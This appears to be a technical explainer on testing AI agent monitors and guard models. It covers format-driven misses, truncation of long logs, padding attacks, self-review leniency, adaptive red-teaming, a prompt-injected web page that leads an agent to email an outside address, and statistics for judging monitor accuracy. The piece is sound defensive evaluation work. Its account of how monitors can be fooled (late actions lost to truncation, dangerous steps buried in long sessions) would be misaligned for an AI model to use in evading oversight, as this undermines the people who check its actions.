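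| Monitor | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 88.5% | 94.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| BraveGuard | 81.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 71.0% |
| HazardAuditor after ordinary fine-tuning | 82.0% | 91.0% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| HazardAuditor, final version | 94.0% | 95.5% | 86.5% | 87.5% |

The paper attributes the weak results of earlier guards on Hermes and OpenClaw to unfamiliar formats. Unfamiliarity can't be the main reason for BraveGuard's weak results on OpenClaw, because it trained on OpenClaw logs and still did worst on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did worst on OpenClaw, so those runs are probably harder to judge.

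The common format doesn't seem to explain HazardAuditor's lead either. After ordinary fine-tuning on logs converted to that format, HazardAuditor was about as accurate as BraveGuard. The improvement came from a second stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and kept long explanations from dominating the training.

A format mismatch can also affect a guard's answers. AgentDoG 1.5 scored between 10.5% and 21% in this test, where guessing would give 50%. Most likely, the software often couldn't read a verdict from the model's output.

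Conversion can also remove evidence. HazardAuditor's software drops timestamps. When a log is longer than 16,000 tokens, it keeps only the beginning, so the guard may never receive a harmful action that occurs late in a long session.

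## Testing a monitor's input format

An average accuracy score like HazardAuditor's doesn't show how many misses come from the way the software converts its logs. A developer can find out by testing the view separately while keeping the monitor's model and policy fixed. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Attacks on the monitor come last so that testers don't spend time on faults a simple check would have found.

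| Step | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the view | Text that the software drops, cuts or relabels without warning |
| 2. Render the same labelled cases in two views | Misses that come from the view and not from harder cases |
| 3. Compare the verdicts case by case | A view that fixes some misses and creates others |
| 4. Add harmless padding | Errors that appear only in long sessions |
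| 5. Try formats absent from training | Dependence on a familiar layout |
| 6. Use freshly generated actions, if a model reviews itself | Leniency toward its own work |
| 7. Let testers adapt to the monitor | Weaknesses that no fixed test set contains |

### Writing the view down

The description should cover the four choices that define a view, along with the length limit, the threshold and the code that reads the monitor's verdict. The developer should also save the exact text the monitor receives for a few real sessions, because the code may not match its documentation. In the email session, the saved text would show whether all six entries arrive and whether the web page is mislabeled.

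Software can then check the format without a model. It renders every labelled case and looks for harmful and harmless cases whose rendered text is identical, because no monitor can tell them apart.

The developer also has to decide what counts as one case. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) recommends that anyone evaluating an agent monitor state the unit and the time horizon, because either can change the conclusion. For example, the agent runs that Caldwell and colleagues collected average 49 calls. If a judge wrongly flags 7.2% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, about 97% of harmless runs of that length will contain at least one false alarm.

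### Rendering the same cases twice

The labels should come from people who read the full record, as Caldwell and colleagues' graders did. Someone who labels a case from the shorter view may overlook the same harm the monitor missed, and then the test won't count it as a miss.

If the monitor gives scores, the developer should use separate cases to set a threshold for each view, so that both views flag the same share of harmless cases. Otherwise a view that merely raises every score will seem to catch more.

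A test should count unreadable verdicts separately. When Chen and colleagues padded inputs to 32,768 words, 39.7% of the outputs from one guard, WildGuard, didn't follow the required format. They scored these outputs as wrong, whereas Caldwell and colleagues left out the 0.7% of decisions they couldn't read. In a product, an unreadable verdict either blocks the action or lets it through, and the test should score it according to which of these the product does.

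A judge that samples its answers will change some verdicts even when the view stays the same. If it flags a case 30% of the time, two runs on identical text will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Running the judge twice on one view gives a baseline flip rate, the share of verdicts that change, to compare with the flip rate between views.

### Comparing case by case

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) compares two guardrail interfaces on 80 requests that a guardrail should permit.

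| | Succeeded with the new interface | Failed with the new interface |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded with the old interface | 58 | 2 |
| Failed with the old interface | 13 | 7 |

Only the 15 requests with different outcomes help to show which interface is better. If the two were equally good, each of those 15 would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 is then

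*p* = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105) / 2¹⁵ = 0.007

where 1, 15 and 105 are the numbers of ways to choose zero, one and two requests out of 15. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. It assumes that the cases are independent, but these requests came in pairs from 40 scenarios. The paper therefore also resampled whole scenarios and found a gain of 13.75 percentage points, with an interval from 5 to 23.75. Calls from one agent run are related in the same way, so a developer should resample whole runs.

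Harmful and harmless cases need separate tests, since a flipped verdict changes the number of misses in harmful cases and the number of false alarms in harmless ones. Separating types of harm also helps. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on clinical agents, warns that a paired test can miss effects that cancel out. If a new view catches ten injections that the old view missed, but misses ten deletions that the old view caught, McNemar's test on the combined cases finds no difference.

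Paired comparison can also reveal a small but consistent difference. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares kinds of pushback that make a model change its answer. Two kinds had overall success rates less than a percentage point apart, but on questions where only one of them worked, one kind succeeded about three times as often as the other. A developer should report the size of the difference as well as the *p*-value, because a consistent difference may still be too small to matter.

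Developers can also compare verdicts on live traffic. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes running a new policy in the background alongside the live one and inspecting the cases where they disagree. Someone still has to decide which verdict was right in each case.

### Padding, new formats and fresh actions

Long coding sessions can contain more than 500,000 tokens, far more than most test transcripts. *Classifier context rot* put 800,000 tokens of harmless activity in front of transcripts in which an agent disables a firewall. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 then missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often. Detection was worst when the action was in the middle, so a test should include harmless activity both before and after it.

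The harmless cases need padding too. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors* that, on a simulated bank-transfer task, monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than harmful ones once transcripts exceeded 30,000 tokens. A test that pads only the harmful cases wouldn't detect this problem.

To test how well a guard handles unfamiliar formats, its developer can leave one format out of the training data. *Classifier context rot* describes a version of GPT-4.1 trained to find one-line attacks in long transcripts. It became much better at a very similar test, but its gain on the firewall transcripts wasn't statistically significant. A developer using a guard trained by someone else can rewrite the same cases in another format, such as a JSON log, and compare the verdicts with McNemar's test.

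Public rankings of guardrail models may not cover the input format a product uses. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, scored the models on 7,232 user prompts and left the slot for the assistant's reply empty. Its ranking therefore doesn't show how well the models judge replies or agent logs.

When the same model serves as both agent and monitor, a test that uses recorded actions from other models can miss the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. The developer should have the agent produce new actions, then label them by their results, for example by running a project's tests on the agent's code. The monitor should then rate each action twice, once in the product's layout and once in a fresh context.

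The last step is to let testers who know what the monitor sees try to get harmful cases past it. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks fixed and found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from at most 0.5% to 23%, depending on how testers adapted. Testers should put the same amount of effort into attacking both views.

### How rare violations change precision

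Precision on a test set can be far higher than in use, because test sets usually contain more harm. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Caldwell and colleagues publish the share of calls each judge flagged, which is enough to calculate *f*. Given the request and earlier calls, GLM-5.2 flagged 13.3% of all calls, and 49.9% of those flags were wrong. Harmless calls made up 92.3% of all calls, so *f* = 0.133 × 0.499 / 0.923, or about 7.2%. The same calculation gives about 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 given only the request.

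The table applies these rates to 100,000 calls, of which one in 1,000 is a violation.

| | GLM-5.2, request and earlier calls | Claude Opus 4.8, request only |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87% | 94% |
| False positive rate | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| Precision on the test set, with 7.7% violations | 50% | 39% |
| Violations caught, out of 100 | 87 | 94 |
| False alarms | about 7,200 | about 12,500 |
| Precision with 0.1% violations | 1.2% | 0.7% |

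If one call in 1,000 is a violation, the Opus setting raises about 750 extra false alarms for each extra violation it catches, compared with about nine on the test set. At that base rate, GLM-5.2's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct.

These rates may not hold in ordinary use. The test tasks tempt agents to break the rules, so even the agents' harmless calls may look more suspicious than usual. At the same base rate, auto mode's published recall of 83% and false positive rate of 0.4% would give 83 catches, 400 false alarms and a precision of 17%. That precision is still low, but far fewer flags would need a second look.

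A benchmark with rare events can still overstate a monitor's precision if those events are even rarer in deployment. *StepShield* (2026) calculates a precision of 60% for a judge with a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, using a base rate of 8.1% that it calls realistic. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the same judge would have a precision of 1.7%.

The true base rate is usually unknown in advance. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends stating the assumed rate and reporting precision over a plausible range. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, which raises the base rate among the cases the monitor reads. Suppose fixed rules let 90,000 of the 100,000 calls skip review, and none of those is a violation. GLM-5.2 would still catch 87 violations but raise only about 710 false alarms, for a precision of 11%. This assumes its false positive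 rate stays the same on the remaining calls, which may be harder to judge.

### What 52 cases can show

The 17% miss rate that Anthropic reports for auto mode corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases. For a miss rate *p* on *n* cases, the 95% Wilson interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

which here runs from 9% to 30%. The false alarm rate is much more certain. Forty false alarms in 10,000 calls give an interval from 0.3% to 0.5%.

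The Wilson interval also works when a monitor makes no mistakes. With no misses in 52 cases, the usual method, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, gives an interval of 0% to 0%, while Wilson's runs from 0% to 7%. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for this reason. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual method on small test sets. It also argues against using it for F1 at any sample size, because F1 isn't a simple average. It finds that resampling performs poorly on small sets too, so the interval above, from 40 scenarios, is only a rough guide.

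Suppose a second view misses five of the same 52 cases. Its miss rate is 10%, and its interval, 4% to 21%, overlaps widely with the first view's. Even if the second view fixed four of the first view's nine misses and created none, McNemar's test would give *p* = 0.125. For *p* to fall below 0.05, it would have to fix at least six misses without creating any, or at least eight if it created one.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 17% to 10%, a developer needs about 370 harmful cases per view if they test each view on different cases. If they test both views on the same cases, and the monitor catches 9% of them only with the new view and 2% only with the old one, about 175 cases are enough.

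Harmless cases are easier to collect, but the test may need many more of them. If a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless cases, we can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming the 0.09% target above would therefore take more than 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

### Finding the cause of a miss

If a monitor lets the email to the outside address through, the developer can look for the cause by changing one element of the input at a time.

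| Suspected cause | Change to test it | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Add the web page to a view that had only the request and the email | The monitor now flags the email |
| Distraction | Cut a long page down to the planted sentence and keep its label | The monitor flags the email only after the cut |
| Mislabelled roles | Change the page's label from "user" to "tool output" and keep every word | The monitor flags the email only with the correct label |
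| Weak model | Give a stronger model the same text | Only the stronger model flags the email |

Each test needs a matching harmless session. When the developer adds the web page, the page in the harmless session could list Ruth as the project's contact, at the same outside address. If the monitor flags the email in both sessions, it has become stricter but isn't using the page's content. In the harmless session for the label test, the user really did name the address, so a monitor that uses labels properly should allow the email.

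The planted sentence may also have led the monitor to approve the email. To test this, the developer can replace the sentence with a neutral note that the page contains a request to send summaries to this address. The note keeps the information but removes the instruction. If the monitor now flags the email, the sentence probably influenced it.

Sometimes no single change helps because the monitor needs two pieces of information together, such as the rule and the tool outputs in the job-cancellation test by Yang, Zhou and colleagues. The developer can then start with a short, complete and correctly labelled version that the monitor gets right, and remove one element at a time.

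If a stronger model also misses the email in the short version, the policy may be unclear, and people should then judge the same text. Even with the full record, Caldwell and colleagues' five experts were unanimous on only 88.1% of calls, so experts might disagree about some apparent misses.

If a change fixes a single miss, that could be due to chance or to something unusual about that case. The developer should test each change on all the misses and their harmless counterparts, and count how many verdicts it corrects and how many it makes wrong.

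### Published guidance

Artificial Analysis writes that guard models have no common evaluation standard. General guidance exists, but it covers only parts of this procedure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 for organisations that test language models and agents. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published a related guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide treats prompt formatting as part of the test protocol and advises evaluators who refine the protocol to document each change and its effect. It does not cover safeguard tests or agent evaluations.

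UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which covers safeguards against misuse, recommends that developers state what a safeguard must achieve, list the safeguards they plan to use, collect evidence that includes attacks by testers, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether all this is enough. Reassessment matters for a monitor's view of a conversation because a new tool or a longer session can change what the monitor receives even if nobody edits its prompt.

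The closest guidance for agent monitors is GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, which deals with monitors that review AI companies' own agents after they have acted. GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that companies report:

- the share of agents' outputs that they monitor,
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer,
- the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate,
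- the delay between an attack and its detection.

GovAI also wants the synthetic attacks to resemble real ones. It criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag an attack but not how often the flag passes later filters. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything employees had flagged independently, which GovAI considers weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI does not recommend that companies publish the monitor's view, so outsiders could have all these figures and still not know what the monitor read.
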